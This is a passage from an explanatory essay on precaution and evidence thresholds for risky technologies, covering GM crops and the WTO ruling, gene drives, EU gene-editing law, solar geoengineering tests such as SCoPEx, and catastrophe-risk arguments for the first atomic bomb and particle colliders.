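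By then the United States, Canada and Argentina had complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO). According to the WTO's (2006) summary of the ruling, its panel found that, despite the EU's denial, a moratorium had existed from June 1999 to at least August 2003 and had caused undue delay. The panel found undue delay for 24 of the 27 products the complainants had listed. It also ruled against bans by individual member states on crops the EU had already approved, because those governments had not based them on proper risk assessments.

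The WTO's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health, reproduced in FAO's *Introducing the WTO SPS and TBT Agreements*, normally requires a country to base such restrictions on a risk assessment and not to keep them without sufficient scientific evidence. When the evidence is insufficient, Article 5.7 allows a government to act provisionally on the information it has, but the government must seek the missing information and review the measure within a reasonable time.

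In a 2003 case about Japanese restrictions on apples, the WTO's Appellate Body held that evidence is "insufficient" when it does not allow an adequate risk assessment. Doubts that remain after an adequate assessment do not make it insufficient. The national crop bans failed this test. According to InforMEA's *European Communities — Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products* (2006), the panel saw no sign that the evidence had been too limited for an assessment. EU scientists had already assessed the crops. In 2008, in a dispute over hormone-treated beef, the Appellate Body accepted that evidence can become insufficient again if new research casts doubt on earlier conclusions.

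The WTO panel did not decide whether GM crops were safe. In its full report, *European Communities* (2006), it also declined to say whether the precautionary principle had become a general rule of international law. The Oakland Institute's *Summary of the conclusions and recommendations* concludes that the panel merely criticized the EU for not applying its own rules properly. This fairly describes the finding on the moratorium, which the panel treated as a procedural delay, but it understates the finding on the national bans, which the panel faulted for lacking scientific support.

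### What the evidence came to show

*Genetically Engineered Crops*, a 2016 report by the US National Academies, reviewed more than 900 studies and found no substantiated evidence that foods from GM crops were less safe than other foods. It also compared long-term health records from North America, where people had eaten GM foods since the mid-1990s, with records from western Europe, where people had eaten very little of them. It found no pattern in cancer, obesity or several other conditions that suggested harm from GM food. This comparison is crude, since the two populations differ in many other ways, and the report acknowledged that subtle or slow effects are hard to detect. It did find harm to farming, because weeds and insects had evolved resistance where farmers relied too heavily on one herbicide or one toxin built into the crop.

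The best-known study to report harm came from the French biologist Gilles-Éric Séralini and his colleagues in 2012. For two years they fed 200 rats a GM maize that tolerates the herbicide Roundup, or Roundup itself, or an ordinary diet. They reported tumours in 30% of the untreated females and 50% to 80% of the females in the treated groups. Each group had only ten rats of each sex, so these percentages represent three untreated rats and five to eight rats in each treated group. If the diets made no difference, a gap as wide as three against eight would appear by chance about 7% of the time. The study also compared nine treated groups with the same ten untreated rats, which made it more likely that at least one treated group would have more tumours by chance. The strain of rat it used often develops tumours anyway.

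The journal retracted Séralini's paper in 2013. Its editor had found no fraud but considered the results inconclusive, and another journal republished the paper the next year. Séralini replied that Monsanto, which made the maize, had also relied on blood and urine tests from groups of ten rats. He had a point, since groups that small could not establish safety either.

The EU then paid for G-TwYST, a larger experiment on the same maize. Steinberg and colleagues reported in 2019 that they had fed the maize to rats for two years, with 50 of each sex per group in the cancer study, and found no adverse effects. If 30% of untreated rats develop tumours, a study needs about 42 rats per group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling to 60%. With ten per group, the treated rate would have to reach almost 90% for the same chance of detection. An earlier EU project, GRACE, had fed a different GM maize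 to rats for up to a year and also found no harm.

### Why the evidence did not settle the dispute

Experiments could resolve some disagreements about facts. In 1999 American researchers found that pollen from insect-resistant maize killed monarch butterfly caterpillars in the laboratory. Field studies published two years later showed that caterpillars rarely ate enough of the pollen to be at much risk, and this worry faded.

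Other disagreements were about what should count as harm and what GM crops should be compared with, so people could accept the same data and still disagree about whether to allow the crops. Around 2000, British researchers split about 60 fields for each of several crops, planting one half with a herbicide-tolerant GM variety and the other with a conventional one. In the beet and spring oilseed rape fields, the GM halves had fewer weeds, weed seeds and butterflies. A farmer might consider this a success, but a conservationist would be concerned that birds had less food. In the maize fields, the GM halves had more weeds, but largely because farmers had sprayed the conventional halves with atrazine, a powerful herbicide that the EU was about to ban.

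Opponents also wanted epidemiological studies of how eating GM food affects people. *No scientific consensus on GMO safety* (Hilbeck et al., 2015), a statement with some 300 signatories, objected that there were none. The National Academies' committee had much the same evidence, and the disagreement was largely over whether feeding trials, chemical comparisons and national health records were enough without such studies. Because millions of people had eaten GM food for 20 years, they were probably enough to rule out a large and rapid harm, though not a small or slow one.

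In 2015, the EU let governments ban the cultivation of an approved crop for reasons such as farm policy or land use, without claiming that it was dangerous. Nineteen of the 28 member states used this power for all or part of their territory. No safety trial could reverse those bans, because the governments had not based them on safety.

### The argument from ruin

In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis is the wrong method for some harms. They call a harm "ruin" if the system cannot recover from it, as when a gambler has no money left to bet. If an action is suspected of risking severe worldwide harm to health or the environment, they would forbid it until its proponents show with near-certainty that it is safe. They apply this rule to GM crops because modified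 plants can spread and because the world depends on a few staple foods.

If each exposure carries an independent one-in-1,000 chance of ruin, the chance of surviving 1,000 exposures is about 37%, and the chance of surviving 5,000 is below 1%. Even a much smaller risk makes ruin almost certain if it is repeated often enough, and no earlier benefit can compensate for ruin.

This conclusion depends on what the probability refers to. Suppose a crop has a one in 1,000 chance of being bound to cause a catastrophe and is otherwise harmless. Planting it for 1,000 seasons still carries a total risk of one in 1,000, because the uncertainty is about the crop and does not recur each season. The risk does accumulate if companies introduce 1,000 different crops, each with its own independent chance of catastrophe, so the argument applies better to a policy of approving new crops indefinitely than to any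 single crop. Even then, ruin becomes almost certain only if the risk from each new crop does not fall quickly enough. If each crop were half as risky as the one before, the total could never exceed twice the risk of the first. Taleb and colleagues could reply that nobody knows whether the risk is falling, since we would expect a long quiet period before a rare catastrophe.

It is also unclear why genetic modification belongs in this class and conventional breeding does not. Taleb and colleagues rely on the long record of gradual selection, but since the 1930s breeders have also irradiated seeds to produce random mutations and have released thousands of the resulting varieties. Conventional crops can spread a weakness widely too. In 1970 a fungus destroyed about 15% of the American maize harvest because most of the country's hybrids shared a conventionally bred trait that made them vulnerable.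 This supports the worry about uniform crops but gives no reason to single out GM ones.

The rule also has trouble with Steel's consistency test, because someone could equally suspect that doing without a crop will lead to famine when the climate changes or a new plant disease spreads. Taleb and colleagues compare arguing from the risk of famine to urging poor people to play Russian roulette to escape poverty, but the comparison assumes that growing the crop is the dangerous choice, which is the point in dispute.

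The ruin argument is therefore sound for a technology with a credible route to irreversible global harm and a risk that keeps recurring. Nobody has shown such a route for the GM crops now on sale. One is easier to describe for mirror-image bacteria, hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of natural molecules, which immune systems might fail to recognise.

### Golden rice

Golden rice is the standard example of how refusing a new technology can cause harm. In 2000 the biologists Ingo Potrykus and Peter Beyer announced a rice containing beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds and kills children in countries where poor families eat little but rice.

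In *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* (2014), the economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated that India had lost about 1.4 million life years over a decade because of the delay in approving Golden Rice. They treated approval as hard to reverse, so that a government gains something by waiting for more information. They calculated that the perceived costs of approval must have been about $199 million a year to justify India's delay.

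The estimate rests on two doubtful assumptions: that the rice could have been available in 2002, and that regulation and opposition held it back. The first version contained little beta-carotene, and researchers didn't report one with up to 23 times as much until 2005. Stone and Glover argued in 2016 that breeders had also struggled to produce a variety that yielded as well as the rice farmers already grew. The benefit also depends heavily on how many people would eat the rice. Stein, Sachdev and Qaim estimated in 2006 that golden rice could remove between 9% and 59% of India's disease burden from vitamin A deficiency. The figure of 1.4 million is best read as the benefit a working product would have brought, only part of which was lost because of regulation.

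Later delays are easier to blame on the evidence threshold. The Philippines approved golden rice for cultivation in 2021, and farmers began to grow it. In April 2024 the country's Court of Appeals revoked the permits until the agencies involved submitted proof of safety. By then, regulators in several countries had judged the rice safe to eat.

### Gene drives

A GM crop mostly stays where farmers plant it and usually does poorly without their care. A gene drive is a genetic change that engineers design to spread through a wild population. An animal normally passes on one of its two copies of each gene, so about half its offspring inherit a genetic change present in only one copy. A typical gene drive also carries the instructions for CRISPR, a molecular tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place. In an insect with one copy of the drive, CRISPR cuts the matching spot on the partner chromosome.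 The cell repairs the cut by copying the drive into it, so nearly all the offspring inherit the drive. The drive can therefore spread even if it harms the insects that carry it.

The main proposed use of gene drives is against malaria, which kills about 600,000 people a year, most of them young African children. In 2018 a team at Imperial College London reported a drive that disrupts a gene female mosquitoes need to develop normally. Females with two altered copies could neither bite nor lay eggs, and the drive wiped out caged populations within 7 to 11 generations.

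The European step-by-step rule assumes that a technology can be tested at a scale between caged experiments and full release, such as in a small fenced field. For a gene drive, this intermediate step may not exist. Noble and colleagues modelled how such drives spread in 2018 and found that a few escaped animals would often be enough to establish one in a new population. The first trial in the open may fail, since mutations can make mosquitoes resistant to the drive's DNA cutting. But if it works, it could become the full deployment, so researchers would need most of their evidence before it began.

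Target Malaria, a research group funded largely by the Gates Foundation, tried to fill in the missing steps with mosquitoes that carried no gene drive. In 2019 it released several thousand sterile males in a village in Burkina Faso. In the next stage it released males that father mostly sons. Researchers can use such releases to learn how far mosquitoes fly, how long they live and whether villagers accept the work, but not how a gene drive would spread. In August 2025, days after the second kind of release, the military government sealed the group's facilities and suspended the project. The experiment was meant to provide evidence for deciding whether to release a gene drive, which could spread by itself, unlike the modification being tested.

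International rules set no firm threshold for how safe a gene drive release must look. In November 2018, the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity, a treaty that nearly every country except the United States has joined, called on governments to take a precautionary approach to gene drives. Under their decision, governments should consider a release, even an experimental one, only after a sound case-by-case risk assessment and with measures in place to limit harm. Where appropriate, they should also seek or obtain the consent of indigenous peoples and local communities who might be affected. The decision fell short of the moratorium that campaigners wanted. In October 2025, members of the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), which include governments and conservation groups, narrowly rejected a moratorium on releasing genetically engineered wild species. They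 adopted a policy of judging each case separately, but IUCN votes do not bind governments.

### Gene-edited plants in EU law

Gene editing can change a few letters of a plant's DNA without adding a gene from another species. In 2018 the European Court of Justice ruled that plants edited this way were still GM organisms under Directive 2001/18, because the directive exempted only older techniques with a long safety record. The EU has since lowered its requirements for some modified plants.

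On 17 June 2026 the European Parliament adopted new rules for plants made with these "new genomic techniques", by 431 votes to 201 with 29 abstentions, according to Food Ingredients First's *NGT update* (2026). The law entered into force on 16 July, but most of it applies only from 17 July 2028, according to Mondaq's *EU Regulation On Gene-edited Plants Enters Into Force* (2026). In late 2026, developers are therefore still working mostly under the old rules.

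The regulation creates two categories. The first, NGT-1, is for plants whose genetic changes are limited in number and type and could have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding. Once officials verify this, the plant needs no GM authorisation, though the seed bags must carry a label and organic farmers may not use it. Plants with larger or more complex changes fall into the second category, NGT-2, and still need a risk assessment and authorisation. Member states may ban their cultivation even after the EU approves them, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels* (2026).

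Developers of NGT-1 plants now have to prove that the plants are similar to conventional ones, rather than that they are safe. This makes sense if conventional breeding is safe enough, since two plants with the same DNA pose the same risk however breeders made them. The French food safety agency objected to the criteria in the Commission's 2023 draft, arguing that the number and size of the changes are a poor guide to a plant's effects. The EU's food safety authority replied in 2024 that changes of the same kind and number already occur in conventional plants. Both statements can be true, and the choice between them depends on whether the law should be based on equivalence or on harm.

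Parliament made an exception based on a plant's effects. A plant that tolerates herbicides or produces a known insecticidal substance cannot be NGT-1, even if breeders could have obtained the same mutation by chance. The British field trials had found this kind of harm, which came from how farmers used the crop and would not have shown up in a test of its DNA.

The law covers only plants. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026) lists the lack of a similar route for farm animals and microorganisms among the law's remaining limitations. A developer who wanted to release a gene-drive mosquito in Europe would still have to apply under the 2001 directive and follow its step-by-step rule.

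## Solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering is the deliberate cooling of the Earth by reflecting slightly more sunlight back into space. Like a gene drive, it has no obvious stage between the laboratory and full use, in this case because a small trial would have no measurable effect on the climate.

The most discussed method is stratospheric aerosol injection. Aircraft would release sulphur dioxide about 20 kilometres up in the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather. The gas would turn into an aerosol of fine sulphuric acid droplets, which would scatter some incoming sunlight. The droplets fall out within a year or two, so the flights would have to continue for as long as people wanted the cooling. The method would not remove the carbon dioxide that causes the warming.

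Large volcanic eruptions do the same thing naturally. In June 1991 Mount Pinatubo, in the Philippines, put about 20 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere. The planet cooled by about 0.5°C in 1992, then warmed again as the resulting droplets fell. The Asian summer monsoon was much weaker in 1992, and the ozone layer thinned measurably.

Pinatubo is good evidence that the method would cool the Earth, but weaker evidence of what decades of spraying would do. The cloud disappeared before the oceans had fully responded, so a lasting cloud of the same thickness would cool the planet more. The effect on rain would also differ, because monsoons depend on the temperature difference between land and sea, and a brief dimming cools the land much faster than the sea. In *Can we test geoengineering?*, MacMynowski, Keith and colleagues (2011) varied the strength of sunlight in a climate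 model. For the same amount of global cooling, rainfall over India changed up to seven times as much when the sunlight rose and fell over two years as when it changed slowly. A permanent programme would therefore probably reduce rainfall less for each degree of cooling than Pinatubo did.

### The 2010 biodiversity decision

In October 2010 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity, who later adopted the decision on gene drives, agreed on guidance about geoengineering, published in *Climate-related Geoengineering and Biodiversity*. It asks governments to hold back any geoengineering that could affect biodiversity until an "adequate scientific basis" justifies it and they have properly weighed the risks. The 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence sets a similar condition.

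Damage to biodiversity triggers this threshold, though social, economic and cultural effects must then be considered too. A footnote extends it to any technology that deliberately reduces sunlight, or removes carbon from the air, on a large scale. The burden of proof implicitly falls on whoever wants to act, because activities large enough to affect biodiversity are prohibited by default. Proponents must justify an activity with evidence about the system it would affect, but they do not have to prove it safe. The evidence must be "adequate", which the parties did not define. The only exceptions to the prohibition are small scientific studies in a "controlled setting", which must serve a need for specific data and undergo an environmental assessment first.

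The 2010 decision gives nobody the job of reviewing evidence, so a researcher who believed the evidence had become adequate would have nowhere to submit it. By contrast, a developer of a GM crop in Europe sends its evidence to a national authority, which must reply. The decision also has little legal force. Its opening words only invite governments to "consider" the guidance in light of their own circumstances and priorities, and the United States has never joined the treaty. A government that ignored the decision would face no penalty, although campaigners call it a moratorium.

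The parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity have acknowledged part of this weakness. In 2012 they noted that the precautionary approach and customary international law were still an "incomplete basis for global regulation" of geoengineering, and that no method yet met basic criteria for effectiveness, safety and affordability. In 2024 they reaffirmed the 2010 decision and, according to ETC Group (2024), which campaigns against geoengineering, urged one another to put it into practice.

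### Why a test has to be so large

Four researchers argued in 2010 that nobody could test stratospheric injection without in effect deploying it. One of their reasons concerned the droplets and the other concerned the climate.

An aircraft can spray a little sulphur into clean air, and instruments can track the new droplets for minutes or hours. A real programme would keep spraying into an existing cloud of droplets. According to theory, the fresh sulphur would make those droplets grow. Larger droplets reflect less sunlight for their weight, so the aircraft would have to carry more sulphur. Researchers would need the full cloud to find out how much more.

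The climate's response to a small test would also be lost among ordinary variations in the weather. Two volcanoes, Kasatochi in 2008 and Sarychev in 2009, each released 1.5 to 2 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide, and scientists could not distinguish any effect on the climate. The researchers thought a clear signal would require about 5 million tonnes a year for around a decade, equal to a Pinatubo eruption every four years. According to models, roughly this amount would offset global warming for the next few decades, so the test would amount to deployment. In the models, this amount also reduced summer rain in Africa and Asia, which could affect the food and water of more than two billion people.

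MacMynowski and colleagues worked out how long tests of different strengths would take. They measured strength in watts per square metre, meaning the average reduction in the sunlight that the Earth absorbs. For comparison, doubling the carbon dioxide in the air traps about 3.7 watts per square metre. Natural variation adds random error to each year's measurement, but high and low years partly cancel out, so the error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of years. This gives

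σ = 1 / (s × u × √N)

where u is the strength of the test, N is its length in years, and σ is the likely error (one standard deviation) as a share of the effect itself. The remaining term, s, is the signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the effect of a one-year test at 1 watt per square metre with natural variation. Doubling the strength of a test halves the error, but halving the error by waiting takes four times as long.

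The table applies the formula to the four ratios from their model, for a test at 1 watt per square metre.

| Effect | Signal-to-noise ratio | Years to measure within 50% | Years to measure within 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global temperature | 0.83 | 6 | 23 |
| Rainfall on land worldwide | 0.66 | 9 | 37 |
| Temperature in India | 0.33 | 37 | 147 |
| Rainfall in India | 0.27 | 55 | 219 |

Regional effects take longer to detect because temperature varies more from year to year in a single region, such as India, than in the global average, where hot years in some places often offset cold years in others. At half the strength, every test in the table would take four times as long.

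MacMynowski and colleagues argued that researchers could still learn something from a test short of full deployment. They proposed switching a weak test on and off, because researchers could search the records for a regular pulse, whereas a slight, steady cooling would look much like a pause in global warming. Ten years of testing at 0.4 watts per square metre would show, with 90% confidence, that the climate's response to an intervention large enough to offset doubled carbon dioxide was no more than 1.5°C above the estimate. This limit is loose, because their model warmed by only 2.2°C as carbon dioxide gradually doubled, but it could rule out an extreme response.

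The reply deals with only one of the two reasons. Its model dimmed the sun instead of adding droplets, so the calculation leaves out droplet growth and damage to ozone. A short test would also miss slow changes in the oceans. The two papers hardly disagree about regional rain, the question that matters most to an Indian farmer, because both imply that evidence about it would take decades to gather.

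Staged release, the usual answer to rare or hidden harms, therefore works badly here. If each increase in spraying had to wait until the previous stage's effect on the monsoon had been measured, the second stage might begin fifty years after the first. MacMynowski and colleagues concluded that if governments wanted the option by 2050, they would have to start testing decades earlier or decide without the results.

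### Precaution on both sides

A government that deployed stratospheric injection would risk reducing the monsoon. It would also risk rapid warming if the flights stopped, because the aerosol hides warming without removing its cause. Scientific American's *High-Profile Geoengineering Experiment Shuts Down* uses the usual name for this, "termination shock". If the flights were keeping the world 1°C cooler and a war ended them, much of that degree could return within a decade or so. That is several times faster than the world is warming now, and it would give farmers and ecosystems less time to adapt. The danger depends on how much warming the aerosol was hiding and whether another country could resume the flights in the months before the droplets fell.

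Refusing to deploy leaves people exposed to climate change. *Solar Radiation Management*, a memo from the French foreign policy institute Ifri, cites a UN Environment Programme forecast that warming could peak at between 2.2°C and 3.6°C this century. The OECD points out that governments also promised precaution against climate change in the UN climate convention, in much the same words as the Rio Declaration. An advocate of spraying could cite that treaty in reply to an opponent who cites the biodiversity decision.

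This is close to the problem that Sunstein described, and the more careful versions of the precautionary principle do not fully solve it. Gardiner would apply maximin only where the cautious option guarantees an acceptable minimum, and neither option here does. Cutting emissions quickly would reduce both risks, but it lowers temperatures slowly, and the dispute is about what else to do if governments cut emissions too late.

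Hundreds of researchers have signed the Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement, which, according to Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026), called for an end to public funding of research in the field. The case for non-use does not depend on the aerosol being especially harmful. The world has one climate and nearly 200 governments, and no institution could choose its temperature fairly or guarantee that aircraft would keep flying through a century of wars and elections. A country whose monsoon failed could not prove that the spraying was responsible. More physics research would not create such an institution, but it would create companies and experts with an interest in going ahead and give politicians an excuse to put off cutting emissions. And if only deployment can provide the decisive test, research can never produce the evidence that would justify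 deployment, so it is better to stop research before people have invested in it.

Supporters of research answer that governments may use the technology even if it has not been studied. A government facing lethal heatwaves could start spraying in a hurry, and its neighbours would have to judge the danger with whatever evidence existed. Research can also strengthen the case against deployment, for example if measurements show faster ozone loss than the models predict. The Keutsch Group, a Harvard team that wanted to run an outdoor experiment, warned that the limits of current simulations "may make the simulations look too good." In 2021 the US National Academies recommended a national research programme with clear rules and a heavy emphasis on consulting the public.

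David Keith, a co-author of the 2011 testing paper, thinks the existing evidence is favourable. *Solar geoengineering has no ‘showstopper’ risks, scientist tells New York panel* (2026) reports his view that, for modest cooling balanced between the hemispheres, the harms look small compared with the benefits. He would rather have a trusted assessment of existing science than more science. *Why blocking sunlight to cool Earth is becoming a global policy concern* (Mathur, 2026) reports that UNEP reached a different conclusion the same month, finding major gaps in knowledge and no support for the technology as a viable response to climate change. They differ partly because Keith was judging a moderate programme that runs as planned, while UNEP also counted social consequences and the absence of global rules.

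Governments have not agreed on who should make a trusted assessment. A Swiss proposal for work on the subject failed at the UN Environment Assembly in early 2024. Geoengineering Monitor's *The HOME! Alliance celebrates the defeat of a high-profile solar geoengineering experiment* (2024), written by campaigners, credits Global South countries with blocking a push to "legitimize" the technology.

The argument for non-use is strong against a test big enough to change the climate, because such a test would expose billions of people to the risks of deployment. It is much weaker against an experiment that releases a kilogram of dust.

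### SCoPEx

Keith and the chemist Frank Keutsch proposed an experiment of that size at Harvard, the Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment, or SCoPEx. A balloon about 20 kilometres up would have released between 100 grams and 2 kilograms of material into the wake of its propellers, making a plume about a kilometre long and 100 metres wide. The balloon would then have flown back through the plume to measure how the particles clumped together, reacted with the air and scattered light.

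The SCoPEx team's first choice of material was calcium carbonate, the main mineral in limestone. It should heat the stratosphere less than sulphate does and destroy less ozone, but it does not occur there naturally, so nobody knows exactly how it would react. The experiment could have improved the chemistry in climate models, but it could not have shown how solar geoengineering would affect the monsoon.

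The 2010 decision was probably not an obstacle to SCoPEx. Umweltbundesamt (2019), Germany's environment agency, reads the decision as generally not covering the smallest experiments. The Keutsch Group argued that SCoPEx would not affect biodiversity, because any sulphate the experiment released would be less than an airliner emits in one minute of flight.

The first flight, planned for June 2021 near Kiruna in Arctic Sweden, would have tested the balloon's steering, power and communications without carrying any particles. The Saami Council, which represents the Indigenous Saami people, joined Swedish environmental groups in demanding that the team cancel it. Its *Open letter requesting cancellation of plans for geoengineering related test flights* objected that stratospheric injection could have catastrophic consequences and that nobody had consulted the Saami or Swedish society. The Harvard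 Crimson reported that the council saw "no acceptable reasons" for allowing the project in Sweden or anywhere else.

Harvard's advisory committee recommended suspending the flight until the team had engaged with the public, and the Swedish Space Corporation called it off. The researchers stopped work in August 2023. *An Update on SCoPEx* (Shaw and Stock, March 2024) confirmed that Keutsch was no longer pursuing the experiment, although Harvard would continue other research on solar geoengineering.

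The opponents judged a balloon flight that would have released no particles by the risks of a planet-wide programme. If people treat every experiment as the first step of deployment, they hold research to the standard meant for deployment, and researchers can never establish the "adequate scientific basis". Some campaigners wanted this result. ETC Group welcomed the end of SCoPEx and called stopping open-air experiments "crucial".

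Still, the threshold was not the only cause. Keutsch said he wanted to pursue other research in the field. The team could have answered the complaint about consultation, and the advisory committee thought it should. People who think no evidence could justify dimming the sun would also not consider the missing data a loss.

### Research, companies and bans in 2026

Public funding has continued. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency announced about £57 million in 2025 for research on cooling the climate, including small outdoor experiments. Mathur reports that in October 2026 the EU opened a €35 million tender for research on detecting solar geoengineering, tracing its source and assessing its effects. Such methods would help in enforcing a ban as well as in running a programme. The same month, more than 250 people met in Reykjavik for a summit on intervening in the climate. Heatmap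 News reported that they were deeply divided over money, governance and deployment.

Some companies have not waited for better evidence. Make Sunsets, an American startup, began releasing balloons filled with sulphur dioxide in Mexico in 2022 and sells "cooling credits" to the public. It has told the US Environmental Protection Agency that it has released about 0.1 tonnes in total. Pinatubo released some 200 million times as much. Green Prophet's *What happened to Make Sunsets?* (2026) puts the company's revenue for November 2026 at $10,328, based on the company's own unaudited figures. Stardust Solutions, an American-Israeli company, is a more serious venture. It is developing its own reflective particle and raised $60 million in 2025. In *Planetary Power*, Lazard (2026) argues that governments and companies increasingly pursue these technologies for strategic advantage while the rules lag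 behind. A voluntary threshold for governments is least likely to work under that kind of competition.

The firmest restrictions so far are national or local. After the Make Sunsets launches, Mexico's government said it would prohibit geoengineering, and the company stopped operating there. Tennessee in 2024 and Florida in 2025 banned releasing substances into the air to change the temperature, the weather or the intensity of sunlight. These state laws are binding, unlike the 2010 decision, but they don't specify how much evidence would be enough to lift the bans.

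## Particle colliders and the first atomic bomb

Releasing a kilogram of dust from a balloon cannot harm the whole planet, but some people feared that using the first atomic bomb or either of two later particle colliders even once could end life on Earth. If they were right, the first real test would have caused the disaster, so physicists had to judge the danger by argument.

### Could a bomb ignite the air?

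During the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, physicists asked whether an explosion could make nitrogen, the main gas in air, so hot that its nuclei fused. The fusion would release energy, which might heat the surrounding air and spread the reaction around the planet. Several physicists found persuasive reasons why this could not happen, and the project tested its first bomb in July 1945. James Conant, one of the project's leaders, saw a flash so long and bright that he briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire.

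The best-known calculation is in the Los Alamos report LA-602, which Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller wrote in 1946, a year after the test, so it may not match the wartime reasoning exactly. They compared the energy that fusion would release with the energy that hot electrons would lose as radiation, because the reaction could spread only if the gain exceeded the loss. Air is transparent to most of this radiation, so the energy escapes rather than heating the air nearby. Where data were missing, they chose the most dangerous assumption. For example, nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they assumed that at high energies the nuclei reacted whenever they touched.

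Even so, losses exceeded gains at every temperature. The margin shrank as the air got hotter, and at about 100 billion degrees the losses were less than three times the gains. But to sustain a reaction at that temperature, a bomb would have to heat a ball of air more than 50 metres in radius, which would take over a thousand tonnes of fully consumed nuclear fuel. The report still allowed a "distant" chance that some more complicated kind of burning could spread, and called for further work. In 1979 two physicists at the Livermore weapons laboratory concluded that no explosion could ignite the Earth's air or oceans.

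According to a much-repeated story, the project accepted a specific risk. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported an interview with Arthur Compton, who had directed the project's laboratory in Chicago. She wrote that he would have stopped if the chance of catastrophe had been above three in a million, but that calculation put it slightly lower. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, could not see how any calculation could have produced this figure, since LA-602 contains no probability. Hans Bethe, a leading physicist at Los Alamos, told Kent through a colleague that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large.

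Kent thinks Compton probably did give the three-in-a-million figure, because he never corrected Buck. But Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes Compton as saying it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to run the chance of ending mankind. Taken literally, that rules out even a three-in-a-million chance. The figure is at best evidence of the risk Compton was willing to accept, not of what the physicists had calculated.

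### What a collider might produce

A particle collider accelerates beams of particles and smashes them together. In 1999, press reports asked whether a new machine at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), might destroy the planet. Similar fears later surrounded the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. People worried about three possibilities:

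- Ordinary matter is built from two kinds of quark, called up and down. A clump that also contained strange quarks, known as a strangelet, might be more stable. If it had a negative charge, it could attract nuclei, absorb them and grow until it had converted the whole Earth.
- If space has extra dimensions, gravity may be strong enough at tiny distances for a collision to create a microscopic black hole. Physicists expect such a hole to evaporate almost instantly, by a process called Hawking radiation, but one that didn't might slowly swallow the planet.
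- Empty space may not be in its lowest possible energy state. A violent collision could then start a bubble of lower-energy space that expands at the speed of light and destroys everything it reaches.

The main reply to all three is that similar collisions have long happened in nature without disaster. Cosmic rays are fast particles from space, and some strike the atmosphere with more energy than any LHC collision. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), a report for CERN, argues that such collisions cannot be dangerous because the Earth, the Sun and other stars have survived them for billions of years. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* (Busza, Jaffe and colleagues, 1999) applies the argument to the Moon, where iron nuclei from space have struck the surface throughout its history.

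Earlier machines also provided some evidence of safety. According to *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks* (2008), physicists had searched for strangelets in lower-energy collisions at Brookhaven and CERN and found none. Based on later measurements at RHIC, Ellis and colleagues expected the LHC to produce few or none. Testing at lower energies first resembles staged release, but it can't reveal a danger that begins only at higher energies.

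The Moon's survival under cosmic rays sets an upper bound on the risk, much as in the rule of three. On their most pessimistic assumptions, Busza and colleagues put the chance of catastrophe over RHIC's planned ten years below about one in 100,000. In a note added in 2015, Kent pointed out that at this level of risk, cosmic rays would have been expected to produce one dangerous strangelet during the Moon's lifetime. The Moon would still have had a 37% chance of surviving. The usual 95% confidence requires an expected number of three, which raises the bound to about three in 100,000.

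### Fast products and slow ones

Cosmic-ray collisions differ from collider collisions in how fast their products move. When a cosmic ray hits a nucleus at rest, the products keep its momentum and move at nearly the speed of light. In a collider, two beams meet head-on and their momenta largely cancel, so some products may move more slowly than 11 kilometres per second, the speed needed to escape the Earth's gravity, and remain on Earth.

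In 1999, Dar, De Rújula and colleagues tried to close this gap for strangelets. They considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. If these collisions produced strangelets, some would be slow enough to end up inside newly forming stars and make them explode. From the number of stellar explosions astronomers see, they calculated that the risk from RHIC was below one in 500 million a year. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) describes a loophole that Kent found in this argument. If strangelets typically lasted longer than a millionth of a second but less than a million years, RHIC's could still destroy the Earth, while nearly all of those made in space would decay before they had any visible effect.

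The gap was wider for black holes. CERN's 2003 safety study had relied on the argument that black holes evaporate, which later work by the physicist William Unruh weakened, according to *The Black Hole Case* (2009). Physicists had begun to ask whether they always do. In *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (2008), Giddings and Mangano therefore assumed for the sake of argument that they don't. An electrically charged black hole would slow down as it passed through matter, so the Earth or the Sun would have trapped many of the charged holes that cosmic rays produced, and both have survived. But a neutral hole from a cosmic ray would collide with roughly one particle on its way through the Earth and fly out the other side, so the Earth's survival is not evidence about a slow, neutral hole that stays inside it.

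For this case, Giddings and Mangano considered denser objects. A white dwarf is a burnt-out star with roughly the mass of the Sun and the size of the Earth, and a neutron star is far denser. Such stars could stop even a fast neutral hole. Giddings and Mangano then calculated how quickly a trapped hole would grow, assuming the fastest possible growth in the Earth and the slowest possible growth in the stars.

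How quickly a black hole could consume the Earth depends on the distance below which extra dimensions would make gravity unusually strong. If this distance is less than about 20 nanometres, a hole would take longer than the Sun's remaining lifetime to consume the Earth. If it is more than about 1.5 nanometres, holes made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed known white dwarfs that are over a billion years old. The two ranges overlap, so together they cover every case. For example, with two extra dimensions of the largest size, a hole might consume the Earth in tens of thousands of years, but holes made by cosmic rays would have destroyed white dwarfs like these within a few thousand years.

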